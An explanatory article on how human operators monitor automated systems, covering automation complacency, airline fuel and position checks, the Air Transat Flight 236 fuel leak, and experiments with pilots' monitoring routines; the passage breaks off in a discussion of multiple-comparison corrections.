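# Active monitoring routines for operators of automated systems

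## The problem of watching an automated system

An active monitoring routine requires the person supervising an automated system to read key values at set intervals, record them or say them aloud, and compare them with expected values. Airline crews do this with fuel and position on long flights as they pass waypoints (named points on the planned route). In 2026, Ong and colleagues, a group of clinicians and airline safety staff, presented the practice as an example for medicine.

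A driver can use the same routine on a long road with few petrol stations. Before leaving, she works out how much fuel should remain after every 100 kilometres. At each of those points she reads the gauge, writes the figure down and compares it with the expected value. If she expected half a tank at kilometre 300 and the gauge shows a third, the tank is leaking, the wind is against her, or she miscalculated, and she discovers the problem while she can still turn back.

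Operators need active monitoring routines because people who simply sit in front of the instruments often miss failures. They tend to do worse with machines that rarely fail.

### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) set out the problem in five pages, and researchers still base arguments on it. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one expected. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her argument to training, procedures and design, and uses the word for a solution that worsens the problem it was meant to solve.

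She argues that designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave operators only the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Two jobs remain, and automation makes both harder: monitoring whether the automatic system is working, and taking over or calling someone more experienced when it is not.

An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few actions and the output settles smoothly, whereas under a beginner it swings back and forth around the target. But manual skill fades with disuse, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automated system may perform like a beginner when they have to take over. Something has probably gone wrong by then, and the job requires more skill than usual.

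An operator who controls a process by hand keeps in mind a set of predictions and decisions about it, which Bainbridge called working storage. This takes time to build, so operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been watching an automated system lacks this working storage when he must suddenly act.

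Working storage is close to what later researchers call situation awareness, which is knowing the present state of a system, what it means and what will happen next. For example, a driver with situation awareness knows that a lorry is alongside, that its indicator is flashing, and that it will pull across in a few seconds. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have been watching a task instead of performing it are slower or worse at detecting problems and taking over. A driver may face this when taking the wheel at roadworks after the car has steered itself for an hour. Research on partly automated cars has found that drivers react slowly when they have to resume control and have weaker situation awareness, according to *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (2017). *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018) describes the general size of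 the effect as still difficult to quantify after decades of research.

Watching an automated system does not always weaken the operator's mental picture of it. Bainbridge herself cites a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. Johannsen and Rouse suggested that in an emergency the autopilot freed the pilots to think. The effect of automation therefore depends a good deal on how operators use the attention it frees.

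### Why the watching itself fails

Monitoring an automated system requires vigilance, which is sustained attention to rare signals. Researchers usually measure it by how many signals people detect or how fast they respond. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's 1950 experiments, concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. In *Trust but Verify*, Bhana (2010) told pilots that the decline starts after roughly five minutes. Bainbridge proposed leaving the monitoring to automatic alarms with sound signals, but then asked who would notice if the alarm system stopped working.

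Besides tiring, people's attention also shifts to any other work they have to do, which is sensible when the automated part seems to be working without supervision. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that automation complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real chance of failure warrants, usually because it has been reliable. An example is a household whose boiler has run for ten years without trouble and where nobody has looked at the pressure gauge for the last five.

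Reliable automation can make operators less watchful. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017), a review, reports that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of a failure. In an experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), people caught more failures when the automation failed more often, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

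Automation bias is a related fault in which people accept an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves. A driver shows it when she follows her satnav past a sign that says the road is closed. Researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately before Parasuraman and Manzey explained both in terms of attention. Experiments can still distinguish the two. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues gave people a decision aid that worked correctly many times and then failed. The failure tested for automation bias if the aid gave wrong advice, and for complacency if it gave no advice when it should have. A monitoring routine could in principle help with either fault, but only if the expected value comes from a source other than the system being checked. Checking a satnav's arrival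 time against its own map, for example, would not reveal that a road is closed.

### Does "complacency" explain anything?

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* lists three elements that definitions of complacency usually share. A person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than he should, and performance suffers as a result. How often he should check depends on the risk, and most studies never establish how much checking the risk warrants. Researchers have often measured only the effect on performance, as a missed or late detection, but a person can check a gauge often enough and still fail to see that it is wrong.

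Bagheri and Jamieson, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the missing standard. They modelled the best way to divide looks among the tasks of a flight simulation, one of them automated, and assigned a penalty to departures from it. The best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to data from earlier experiments, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation did incur higher penalties. But these people's monitoring also became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had grown complacent.

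Dekker, a safety researcher, goes much further in *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015). He takes Parasuraman and Manzey's model as his example and repeats a complaint John Flach had made some years earlier, that the explanation is circular. Operators are said to lose situation awareness because they are complacent, and the loss of situation awareness is then given as the evidence that they were complacent. This matters in practice because investigators and prosecutors use these terms. Dekker mentions a criminal case in which the prosecution argued that an operator had lost situation awareness and was therefore negligent in an accident that killed two people. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose paper Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, has pointed out that in ordinary speech the word "complacency" already suggests wilful neglect.

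The dispute dates back to at least 2004, when Dekker and Hollnagel, in *Human factors and folk models*, classed complacency among the field's "folk models", everyday notions that lack a proper scientific basis. Defenders of situation awareness, workload and trust in automation replied that researchers can measure these concepts and that many experiments support them. Another reply, *Broken components versus broken systems*, accepts part of the criticism but argues that whole systems, not individual people, lose situation awareness.

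Dekker's objection seems right about accident reports, where the accident is often the only evidence for the complacency that supposedly caused it. The objection is weaker against an experiment that counts how often people look at an instrument, separately from whether they catch the failure, and compares the count with a standard fixed in advance. Complacency then means checking less often than that standard. This doesn't explain why people check too little, and the cause may well be the rest of their workload or the design of their equipment.

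### The four steps of a routine

An active monitoring routine tries to fix the amount of checking by rule. It has four steps:

1. Read the current value from the instrument.
2. Record it, in writing or aloud.
3. Compare it with the expected value.
4. Act on a difference: check the reading, look for a cause, tell a colleague, or take over.

People can perform some of these steps and skip others. Bainbridge described routine logs as a classic way to force attention onto a system in a steady state, but she doubted their value because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Someone who does this skips the comparison, but the log looks the same as if they had completed the whole routine.

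To make the comparison, the operator has to know what the right value would be. This is easy for a tank that should stay at one temperature, and harder for a batch process in which the correct temperature changes from minute to minute. A screen could display the target beside the reading, but Bainbridge objected that nobody will watch the screen if the automation hardly ever fails, and that a computer able to generate the target could also make the comparison and sound an alarm. The objection is a good one, and a computer should make the comparison wherever it can do so reliably. A human routine still has a place when the expected value comes from an independent source, such as a plan made before departure, or when the operator may have to take over and so needs to know the system's current state anyway.

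Operators need a threshold for acting on a difference between the plan and what is happening. If nobody has said how far the fuel may fall below plan before the crew must act, each person will decide alone, probably with a bias towards carrying on.

Some pilots have built their own routines of this kind. In the survey behind Bhana's article, several said they speak each change of automation mode aloud to stay alert. One described comparing waypoint times and fuel burn with the automated figures, and using that as a reminder to check the altimeters and fuel balance too.

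### Three ways a routine might help

A routine may help simply by ensuring that somebody looks. If the operator's attention drifts to other tasks, checks at fixed intervals bring it back. The length of the interval limits this benefit. If a fault can begin at any moment and then persists, a check every thirty minutes will find it fifteen minutes after it began on average, and thirty at worst, assuming that the operator recognises it at once. A fault that does its damage within two minutes will usually be found too late.

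To support this claim, a study would have to show that people with the routine look at the value more often, or more regularly, than people without it. Showing that they were told to look is not enough. Hollnagel and Dekker stress that work as done differs from work as imagined by those who write procedures. Bhana's survey of pilots at one American airline, published in AeroSafety World (2010), gives some idea of the gap. Of 273 pilots, 32.6% said they tracked actual waypoint time and fuel burn against the predicted values in cruise 86 to 100% of the time, the top band, and 8.1% chose the bottom band, 0 to 15%. These are the pilots' own reports, which probably don't understate how often they checked.

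The wording of the rule may matter. The airline's manual required pilots to verify the programmed route independently, and 89.1% put themselves in the top band for that check. The manual contained very little about checking the automation mode after an interruption, and 20.3% put themselves in the top band for that one. Bhana credits the clear written guidance for the higher figure. He may be right, but a route check before departure is also much easier to remember than a mode check after an interruption.

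Reading, recording and comparing a value may also help the operator remember it and understand the state of the system. Bainbridge cites memory research by Craik suggesting that people remember data better the more they have processed it for meaning. She concludes that an operator may learn less about the plant from a display so well designed that he takes it in without thinking. The same reasoning would favour working out a difference in fuel over glancing at a green light, but it would not favour copying a number, which a person can do without thinking about its meaning.

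People who follow a monitoring routine may remember more than people without one simply because they looked more often, so a fair test compares them with people who saw the same values equally often but neither recorded nor compared them. Besides recall of the values, the test should measure whether participants know what the system is doing, can predict what it will do next, and can take over.

Writing readings down may also help because the record can expose a slow drift that no single reading reveals. Bainbridge pointed out that automation can hide such a drift, because the controller keeps correcting for a developing fault until the trend is past control. For example, if a heated room slowly starts to lose more heat, the thermostat holds it at 20 degrees by running the boiler longer each day. The problem shows up early in a log of gas consumption, but a log of room temperature shows nothing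 for weeks. A value that the automation holds steady is therefore usually a poor one to record.

To support this claim, a study would have to show that operators who keep a record by hand find gradual faults sooner than operators who see only current readings. It should also test a record that the machine keeps automatically. If operators find the faults just as quickly with the automatic record, the benefit came from having a record, and writing it by hand added nothing.

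### What the studies measure

Studies of monitoring rely mostly on three kinds of measure, and a routine can do well on one and badly on another.

Some studies test recall of values, usually with a freeze probe, in which the experimenter stops the task, hides the displays and asks for current values. In a driving simulator, for example, the screen goes blank and the experimenter asks how fast the car was going. This measures at least some of what the person has in mind, but a driver who answers "ninety" may not know that the limit has dropped to fifty. Recall of the values in the routine is also little evidence of what the person knows about other values. Bainbridge noted that even manual operators, who notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for control, may be poor at noticing changes in others.

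In other studies, experimenters plant a signal, such as a light, an altered number or a piece of wrong advice, and record whether and how fast people respond. They know exactly when the signal appeared, so the data are clean. But planted signals usually come far more often than real failures, and people who expect to be tested watch differently. A quick response to a light shows that the person was awake and looking in the right direction, but not that they would have understood a fuel figure that was slightly too low.

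The main question is whether people detect real faults, meaning malfunctions and mistakes that nobody planted. These are rare in any system worth automating, so the evidence tends to come from single incidents. When a crew does catch a fault, it can be hard to tell whether the routine, an alarm or an observant colleague was responsible. A simulated engine failure resembles a real fault more than a test light does, but the experimenter chose it, and the pilot came to the simulator expecting something to happen. Detecting a fault also doesn't guarantee good recall. A person may spot a leak from two entries on a page and be unable to repeat either number a minute later.

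Many of the same studies report workload, the mental effort a task demands, often as rated by the operator. Workload is high when parking in a tight space while other cars wait, and low when driving on an empty motorway. A low rating does not show that the operator is monitoring well. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* warns that the lighter demands of automated driving do not necessarily improve attention and may reduce it. Extra work does not guarantee better monitoring either. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer assistance than without it, because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

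## Fuel and position checks on airline flights

An airline crew crossing an ocean carries a flight plan that lists when the aircraft should pass each waypoint and how much fuel should remain at that point. Before departure, the airline calculates these values from the aircraft's weight, the route and the forecast winds. At each waypoint, the pilots read the clock and the fuel gauges, write both readings beside the predictions and compare them.

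*Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) has one sentence on recorded checks of altitude, fuel and time to destination, and cites no study of whether they work.

### What the crew checks

Air Transat, a Canadian airline, had a fairly full version of the fuel check in its Airbus A330 manual in 2001. GPIAA's *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion* (2004), the Portuguese investigators' report on an accident to one of the airline's A330s, lists the steps. Over each waypoint, the pilots had to check the track and distance to the next one and compare the fuel on board, and the fuel predicted for later in the flight, with the flight plan. They also had to check that the fuel on board plus the fuel used matched the fuel at departure.

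Over an ocean, crews also check their position. The *Sample Checklist* (2023) from OPSGROUP, a trade group for international flight operations, begins when the aircraft is over a waypoint. The crew confirms that the aircraft has moved on to the next leg, checks track and distance against the master copy of the flight plan, confirms the time to the next waypoint and notes the fuel for the position report. A crew reporting by voice on the North Atlantic must tell air traffic control if the estimated time changes by three minutes or more. Ten minutes after the waypoint, the crew records the time, latitude and longitude on a chart.

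Waiting ten minutes after a waypoint to check the position gives an error time to show. Suppose the next waypoint is ten degrees of longitude ahead and somebody has entered its latitude one degree too far north, an error of 60 nautical miles. After ten minutes, which OPSGROUP equates with roughly two degrees of longitude, the aircraft has covered about a fifth of the leg and is about 12 nautical miles off track, which is obvious on a chart and still easy to correct.

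OPSGROUP tells crews to take the aircraft's position from the long-range navigation system that is not steering the aircraft, so that they test one system against another. Under the sample checklist, they can also use the navigation display at its smallest scale to see whether the aircraft is on the route line. This is a quicker but less independent check, because the computer draws the line from the route that somebody entered. If a waypoint is wrong, the aircraft can still appear on the line, so the crew has to find the mistake by comparing track and distance with the flight plan.

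### The rules and their intervals

The UK CAA's *CAT.OP.MPA.280 In-flight fuel management* makes the commander responsible for fuel checks "at regular intervals", but its paragraph on these checks doesn't specify the interval in minutes. At each check, the crew must record the usable fuel remaining, compare actual with planned consumption, check that enough remains to complete the flight and work out how much will be left at the destination. The paragraph doesn't mention adding fuel used to fuel on board, which Air Transat's manual required its crews to do.

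The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) now covers the subject under a different rule number, CAT.OP.MPA.185, according to its *Fuel Implementation Manual* (2025). EASA proposed the new European fuel rules in *Fuel/energy planning and management* (2020), partly to incorporate the latest amendments to Annex 6 of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets standards for the world's airlines.

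The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Oceanic and Remote Continental Airspace Operations* (2025) covers ocean flights. Its guidance is not legally binding, but it rests on a regulation that adopts another ICAO text, Annex 2, the Rules of the Air. The figure of about ten minutes for the position check comes from OPSGROUP's explanation of this guidance.

If crews check fuel at waypoints, the distance between waypoints sets the time between checks. On the Air Transat flight described below, fuel checks were 11 to 54 minutes apart.

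Until 2019, according to OPSGROUP, American crews had to plot their position by hand on paper. The FAA can now authorise an airline to let its crews plot it on an electronic flight bag, the tablet computer that holds their charts and documents. The tablet supplies the chart, but OPSGROUP still tells crews to plot the latitude and longitude and record the time. If the tablet also fetched the fuel figure and entered it in the log, the crew would only have to make the comparison.

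### Finding missing fuel

Here is an invented example of the sum that Air Transat's manual required. An aircraft departs with 60.0 tonnes of fuel. At a waypoint, the flow meters have measured 21.0 tonnes going to the engines, and the gauges show 37.9 tonnes in the tanks.

21.0 + 37.9 = 58.9

60.0 − 58.9 = 1.1

So 1.1 tonnes have left the tanks without passing through the meters, which points to a leak ahead of the meters. If the engines had instead burned an extra 1.1 tonnes, the meters would have counted 22.1 tonnes used, the gauges would still show 37.9, and the sum would be 60.0.

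Comparing the gauges with the flight plan cannot distinguish these two cases. If the plan predicted 39.0 tonnes at this waypoint, the fuel is 1.1 tonnes below plan in both. The comparison can even hide the leak. If the engines have burned a tonne less than planned, the meters read 20.0 and the gauges 38.9. The fuel on board is then only 0.1 tonnes below plan, which hardly anybody would query, but the meter and gauge readings still add up to 58.9.

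The sum can also mislead crews. If fuel leaks out after passing through the meters, they count it as fuel used, so the leak looks like high consumption. A faulty gauge or a wrong figure for the departure fuel can make fuel seem to be missing when there is no leak. Air Transat's manual told crews to suspect a leak if the sum was "unusually smaller" than it should be, but gave no numerical threshold. North Atlantic crews, by contrast, have a three-minute threshold for changes in the estimated time.

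Airbus added the sum to its procedures after an Air France A320 leaked fuel on a flight from Paris to Lorient on 24 August 1997. The crew saw that one wing held 1.5 tonnes less fuel than the other and that the total on board was much lower than expected. They considered a leak, a faulty indication and a refuelling mistake, and they balanced the tanks. One engine stopped for lack of fuel seven minutes before landing.

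### How long a deviation goes unnoticed

The average delay is half an interval only if the first check after a fault begins always catches it. Crews sometimes skip a check or fail to notice the fault when they make one. Let T be the interval between checks and p the chance that any one check catches the fault, assuming this chance is the same for every check and independent of earlier checks.

A deviation that starts at a random moment waits T/2 on average for the next check. Each check that misses it adds another T. The average number of misses before the first success is (1 − p)/p, which equals 1/p − 1. The mean delay is therefore:

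T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

With T = 30 minutes and p = 0.9, the delay is 30 × 0.61, or about 18 minutes. If p falls to 0.5, the delay rises to 45 minutes. Halving the interval to 15 minutes reduces that to 22.5 minutes, so a crew that checks twice as often but catches only half of the problems at each check still takes longer to detect them than a crew that checks every 30 minutes and catches 90%.

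Some delays are much longer than the average. Even at p = 0.9, one deviation in ten lasts more than half an hour and one in a hundred lasts more than an hour. A value of 0.9 may be too high, since few pilots in Bhana's survey said they compared waypoint times and fuel that regularly.

The weakest assumption is that the checks are independent, because whatever distracted the crew at one check may still be distracting them at the next. The formula also assumes that a deviation is equally visible from the moment it starts, but a leak that begins as a trickle is almost impossible to detect at the first check. Both problems arose on the Air Transat flight.

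### Air Transat Flight 236

On 24 August 2001, an Air Transat A330 with 306 people on board took off from Toronto for Lisbon. It carried 46.9 tonnes of fuel, 5.5 tonnes more than regulations required. A week earlier, mechanics had replaced the right engine and fitted a fuel pipe and a hydraulic pipe from different versions of the design. The pipes touched, and during the flight the fuel pipe cracked.

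The crew kept the fuel log as far as 30° West. The table gives their entries in tonnes, with the times the aircraft's computers recorded.

| Waypoint | Time (UTC) | Minimum fuel in plan | Fuel on board | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENE | 01:42 | 32.2 | 39.2 | 7.0 |
| YHZ | 02:17 | 28.9 | 35.8 | 6.9 |
| BANCS | 03:11 | 24.1 | 31.2 | 7.1 |
| 50° West | 03:22 | 23.1 | 30.1 | 7.0 |
| 40° West | 04:08 | 19.0 | 26.2 | 7.2 |
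| 30° West | 04:57 | 14.9 | 21.7 | 6.8 |

The leak began at 04:38, between the last two log entries. It grew from about half a tonne an hour to nearly four tonnes an hour by 04:56. At 30° West the surplus was 6.8 tonnes, 0.4 lower than at the previous waypoint. This was the largest change on the log, and in hindsight the leak caused it. But the surplus had varied by 0.1 or 0.2 tonnes all night, and 6.8 was within 0.2 of its usual level. GPIAA called the reading unremarkable, which seems right.

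Adding fuel used to fuel on board would not have helped much at that point, because less than half a tonne out of nearly 47 was missing at 30° West. This estimate is based on the left engine, which had no leak and was burning about 2.6 tonnes an hour. The two engines together therefore needed about 5.2 tonnes an hour, and subtracting that consumption from the recorded fall in fuel on board gives the missing amount.

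The leak grew quickly after that. The same calculation gives about one tonne missing at 05:03, two at 05:11 and six at 05:30. From a few minutes past five, the shortfall was well beyond anything the crew had seen that night. Anyone who did the calculation would have found it, but no further fuel check was due.

#### The oil readings

At 30° West, during a routine instrument check that began at 04:58, the crew noticed that the right engine had much less oil than the left. When they looked further, they saw that its oil was also much colder, at 65 degrees against 110, and that its pressure was nearly double. All of these readings were within limits, so the aircraft gave no alert. The pilots found the difference by comparing the two engines.

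The leak had caused the unusual oil readings. Fuel flowing to an engine first passes through a device where it cools the engine's oil, and the leak was drawing far more fuel than usual through the device on the right side. A routine check therefore caught a symptom of the leak about twenty minutes after it began. But the manuals didn't cover this combination of readings, and the crew suspected faulty indications. They searched the manuals and radioed the company's maintenance centre while fuel escaped at around ten tonnes an hour. In the formula's terms, the leak had lowered the chance that anyone would catch it, because it produced readings that confused the crew.

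#### How the crew read the imbalance

The A330 had no alert for a fuel leak. Its designers expected the crew to notice one through ordinary fuel monitoring. The aircraft did have an advisory for a fuel imbalance between the wings, but an automatic fuel transfer delayed it. Between 05:11 and 05:30, the fuel computer moved 3.2 tonnes from a tank in the tail into the right wing, which replaced fuel lost from the leaking side. GPIAA puts the delay at about 15 minutes in one passage and about 25 in another.

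By the time the advisory appeared at 05:33, the aircraft had lost more than 6.6 tonnes of fuel. The advisory was a low-level message that required the crew only to monitor the system. They saw that the right wing held less fuel than the left and treated this as an imbalance to correct. At 05:36, working from memory, they opened the valve that connects the two sides and switched off the pumps in the right wing. Fuel from the left tanks then supplied both engines and also flowed out through the leak.

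The printed fuel imbalance checklist included a caution to use the fuel leak procedure instead if crews suspected a leak. Pilots knew the imbalance procedure as a routine follow-up task from simulator sessions on engine failures. This crew had no training on fuel leaks, which few airlines, if any, provided at the time.

Just after opening the valve, the crew noticed that the fuel total was about seven tonnes too low. They checked the loading and planning documents for a mistake and found none. The engines were running normally and fuel flow looked right, as it would with a leak upstream of the meters. Cabin crew looked out at the wings in the dark and saw nothing. The pilots concluded that a computer was giving them false figures, and they still believed this until after the right engine had stopped.

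The crew did act on the fuel figures in one respect, by turning towards Lajes in the Azores at 05:45, when the fuel fell below the minimum for Lisbon. The right engine stopped at 06:13 and the left at 06:26. The captain glided the aircraft to Lajes and landed at 06:45. Eighteen people were injured in the evacuation.

The evidence for what the pilots were thinking comes largely from what they told investigators afterwards, because 90 minutes of the cockpit voice recording were lost when someone restored power to the aircraft on the ground. The fuel quantities and most of the times come from the log and the flight recorders.

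### What another check could have changed

FlightGlobal's *Praise and blame from accident investigators for crew* reported that the investigators had criticised sloppy procedures that made it harder for the crew to discover the leak. But GPIAA thought the crew was highly unlikely to have noticed the problem before 05:33 because the indications were so subtle.

Following the routine exactly would not have helped in that period. The waypoints over the ocean were ten degrees of longitude apart. If the next one lay at 20° West, the aircraft would have reached it at about 05:48, a quarter of an hour after the advisory. A crew making the position check ten minutes after 30° West, at about 05:08, would have had the chart out and the time written down. By then, roughly a tonne and a half of fuel was missing. The OPSGROUP checklist calls for a position and a time at this check, but no fuel figure.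 If the crew had also read the fuel, they would have seen a fall several times larger than any on the log while they were puzzling over the oil, though they might not have believed it.

A check at that point would have helped only if the pilots compared the reading with the right figure. The log compared the fuel on board with the minimum in the plan, and the aircraft had started with about seven tonnes more than that. At 05:33, after the aircraft had lost more than 6.6 tonnes, the fuel on board was still slightly above the minimum. A pilot checking only for enough fuel would have been satisfied until the advisory appeared. To detect the leak, he had to check whether the surplus was still seven tonnes, or do the sum.

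After 05:36 the crew could see the discrepancy, so recording it again would have added little. They lacked a reason to treat it as a leak. GPIAA calculated how much fuel they would have had at landing if they had carried out the leak procedure at 05:45, when they turned for Lajes. Shutting down the leaking engine would have left 5.1 tonnes. The version of the procedure for a leak that the crew cannot locate would have left 3.8 tonnes, and closing only the valve between the two sides would have left about 3.9 tonnes.

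In June 1997, the crew of a Virgin A340 flying from London to Tokyo correctly concluded that they had a fuel leak. They noticed a large fuel imbalance between the wings, watched it for a quarter of an hour, and found that the fuel remaining did not agree with what the engines had used. They followed the leak procedure and returned to London, having lost 20 tonnes of fuel. Comparing fuel used with fuel remaining revealed the leak, as it is meant to, although the imbalance had prompted the crew to make the comparison. The case is thinly documented because British investigators never published a report on it.

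Air Transat responded by training its crews on fuel leaks and standardizing waypoint checks across its fleet, with emphasis on the sum of fuel used and fuel remaining. Airbus and the French authorities sought a computer-based solution. In 2002 Airbus offered A330 operators a modification that automatically compares this sum with the fuel on board at departure and alerts the crew when more than 3.5 tonnes are unaccounted for. On Flight 236, by the estimate used above, that alert would have come at about 05:19, about 14 minutes before the imbalance advisory and before anyone opened the valve.

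A crew could in principle do about as well by hand. If they checked every thirty minutes and caught a shortfall of more than a tonne nine times in ten, they would, by the formula, discover the leak at about 05:21 on average. But this crew was busy with the oil and had no fuel check due for most of an hour, while the computer would have kept calculating. Airbus told operators that the alert did not replace the crew's own fuel monitoring. The crew is still responsible for catching leaks before they reach 3.5 tonnes and for deciding what to do when the alert comes.

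## Experiments with light-aircraft pilots

In an experiment, researchers can give a monitoring task to some pilots and not to others, then compare the two groups. Flight 236 doesn't allow that comparison, because there was no second crew with the same leak and a different routine. The most direct tests have used pilots of light aircraft, who often fly alone and have no colleague to notice what they miss.

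In one set of experiments, pilots navigating by satellite pointed out features on the ground as they passed them. In another, student pilots talked through their instruments every five minutes. Both tasks improved some of the pilots' knowledge of the flight. But the researchers measured knowledge of position and memory for readings, which is weaker evidence that a routine works than earlier detection of faults would be.

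### Moving maps

In good weather, a pilot can navigate by sight. She draws the route on a paper chart, works out when she should reach the next town or lake, and looks for it then. A GPS receiver with a moving map removes most of this work. The screen shows the aircraft's position on the map, so she can see where she is without looking outside.

Casner (2007), in *The Effects of GPS and Moving Map Displays on Pilot Navigational Awareness*, tested in two experiments the common belief that these displays make pilots more aware of where they are. In the first, pilots navigated along a cross-country route, and he compared their perceived awareness with their actual awareness. The two differed markedly, and the pilots showed what he calls a familiar out-of-the-loop effect.

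In the second experiment, different pilots did the same navigation task but took a more active part by pointing out geographical features along the way. Their measured awareness was significantly better, meaning that the improvement was unlikely to be due to chance, though it could still be small. Using different pilots ensured that nobody had seen the route before, but people also differ in how well they navigate.

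Pointing out a lake is close to an active monitoring routine. The pilot looks at the map, expects the lake off the left wing, looks for it and says it is there. She gets the expected value from the map and the reading from the ground, so she tests one source against another. The main difference is that the timing depends on the landscape instead of a fixed interval.

This also limits where pilots can use the method. Pilots in cloud can't see anything to point out, and pilots in clear air have to watch for other aircraft and set up their equipment. The method also covers only position, so a pilot could name every river on the route without checking the fuel.

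*Oops, Wrong Airport*, an article from the American Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), collects stories of pilots who got lost with a working GPS. One pilot, flying from El Paso to North Las Vegas, an area new to him, lined up with a runway at an air force base a few miles from his destination before a controller caught the mistake. His GPS course was correct, but he had just stopped using it and was looking for the airport by eye.

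Another pilot was on the correct GPS course to Rocky Mount-Wilson airport in North Carolina when he saw a different airport, also near Wilson, below him. He concluded that the GPS was leading him past his destination, switched off the autopilot and began an approach to the wrong runway before he and the controller noticed the mistake. He had compared the screen with the ground, as a monitoring routine requires, but when the two differed he trusted the wrong one. The crew of Flight 236 made a similar mistake when they blamed the computer for the low fuel total.

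Of 50 e-mails that AOPA members sent for the article, 22 were about getting lost despite GPS. This doesn't show how often pilots with GPS get lost, because those with a story to tell had the most reason to write.

Airline pilots may have similar trouble. *Flying* magazine's *Keeping Cognitive Skills Sharp*, which summarizes a study in *Human Factors*, describes 16 experienced pilots who flew routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and handling of the controls were still reasonably good after long disuse, but they often struggled to keep track of the aircraft's position with the GPS and map switched off. The result fits Casner's first experiment, though it doesn't show whether an active task would have helped.

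### A spoken briefing every five minutes

The second line of research is closer to the airline fuel check, because it concerns instrument readings and has a fixed interval. Winter, Milner and colleagues designed a briefing for cruise, the quiet middle part of a flight when the autopilot does most of the flying (*Examining the Perception and Effectiveness of a System Awareness Briefing*, 2019). They cite earlier research in which automation gave pilots more time to think ahead, but the pilots' thoughts drifted to unrelated things when the flight was going as expected.

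They modelled the briefing on one that pilots already give before an instrument approach, in which they talk through the landing. The checklist covers the heading, the altitude, what the autopilot is doing, where its navigation information comes from, and the route to the destination. It then covers the name, distance and time of the next waypoint, and the name and location of the one after. Finally, the pilot verifies the engine instruments and system displays and confirms the fuel flow and fuel remaining.

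The handout also included a sample briefing for an airliner on its way to Miami. The speaker gives exact figures for heading, altitude, distance and time, but says only that the instruments are "in the green" and that the fuel is "accurate per our flight plan". The sample thus compares the fuel with an expected value, but a pilot who copied the wording could make that comparison without saying a number.

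Sixty-nine student pilots at one American university took part. All held at least a private licence and had used an autopilot and the Garmin G1000, a set of cockpit screens common in light aircraft. Their average age was 22, and they had about 300 flying hours on average, though the hours varied widely. Winter and colleagues randomly assigned them to two groups. One worked through a short tutorial on the briefing, and the other watched a presentation of the same length about a competition to build a personal flying device.

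Each pilot then flew a simulated Cessna 172, a single-engine aircraft, in good weather from Winter Haven, Florida, towards Blakely, Georgia. They climbed to 4,500 feet, switched on the autopilot and carried on as they would in a real aircraft. The briefing group also had to give the briefing every five minutes.

At minute 43, a lab assistant paused the simulator and blacked out the displays. The pilots left the simulator and answered ten questions about the readings when it was paused. This method is called a freeze probe, and each pilot had only one. The printed questionnaire puts the ten questions after others about the pilot's background and impressions of the flight. If the pilots answered in that order, they had to remember the readings while answering the earlier questions.

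The table shows the average error in each group's answers. The last column gives the p value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the briefing had no effect.

| Reading | Error with briefing | Error without briefing | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading (degrees) | 0.33 | 7.25 | .002 |
| Fuel flow (gallons per hour) | 0.63 | 2.17 | .001 |
| Electrical system (volts) | 3.14 | 7.10 | .028 |
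| Distance (nautical miles) | 6.10 | 8.86 | .198 |
| Time to destination (minutes) | 6.59 | 8.62 | .293 |
| Engine speed (RPM) | 3.06 | 4.03 | .426 |
| Groundspeed (knots) | 2.90 | 3.40 | .577 |
| Fuel remaining (gallons) | 10.04 | 12.03 | .596 |
| Indicated airspeed (knots) | 1.91 | 1.78 | .814 |

Every pilot left in the analysis gave the same answer to the tenth question, about altitude, so there was nothing to compare. The instructions had told them to fly at 4,500 feet, so a pilot could answer correctly without having looked at the altimeter since the climb.

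Pilots who gave the briefing rated their own awareness higher, with an average of 4.08 against 3.59 for the other group (p = .007). Their workload ratings were almost the same as the other group's (1.88 and 1.82), as were their performance ratings (3.94 and 4.00). Talking through the instruments every five minutes apparently didn't feel like much extra work, at least on a quiet flight with no air traffic control to answer.

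### How much of the result survives

That makes twelve comparisons, of which four were significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Someone who makes twelve comparisons has twelve chances of a false alarm. If the briefing did nothing and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be:

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons:

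0.05 / 12 = 0.0042

Only heading and fuel flow meet the threshold. Self-rated awareness (p = 0.007) narrowly misses it, and volts (p = 0.028) is well above it. The Holm method, which relaxes the threshold after each comparison that passes, gives the same result because it requires the third-smallest p value to be below 0.05/10, or 0.005.

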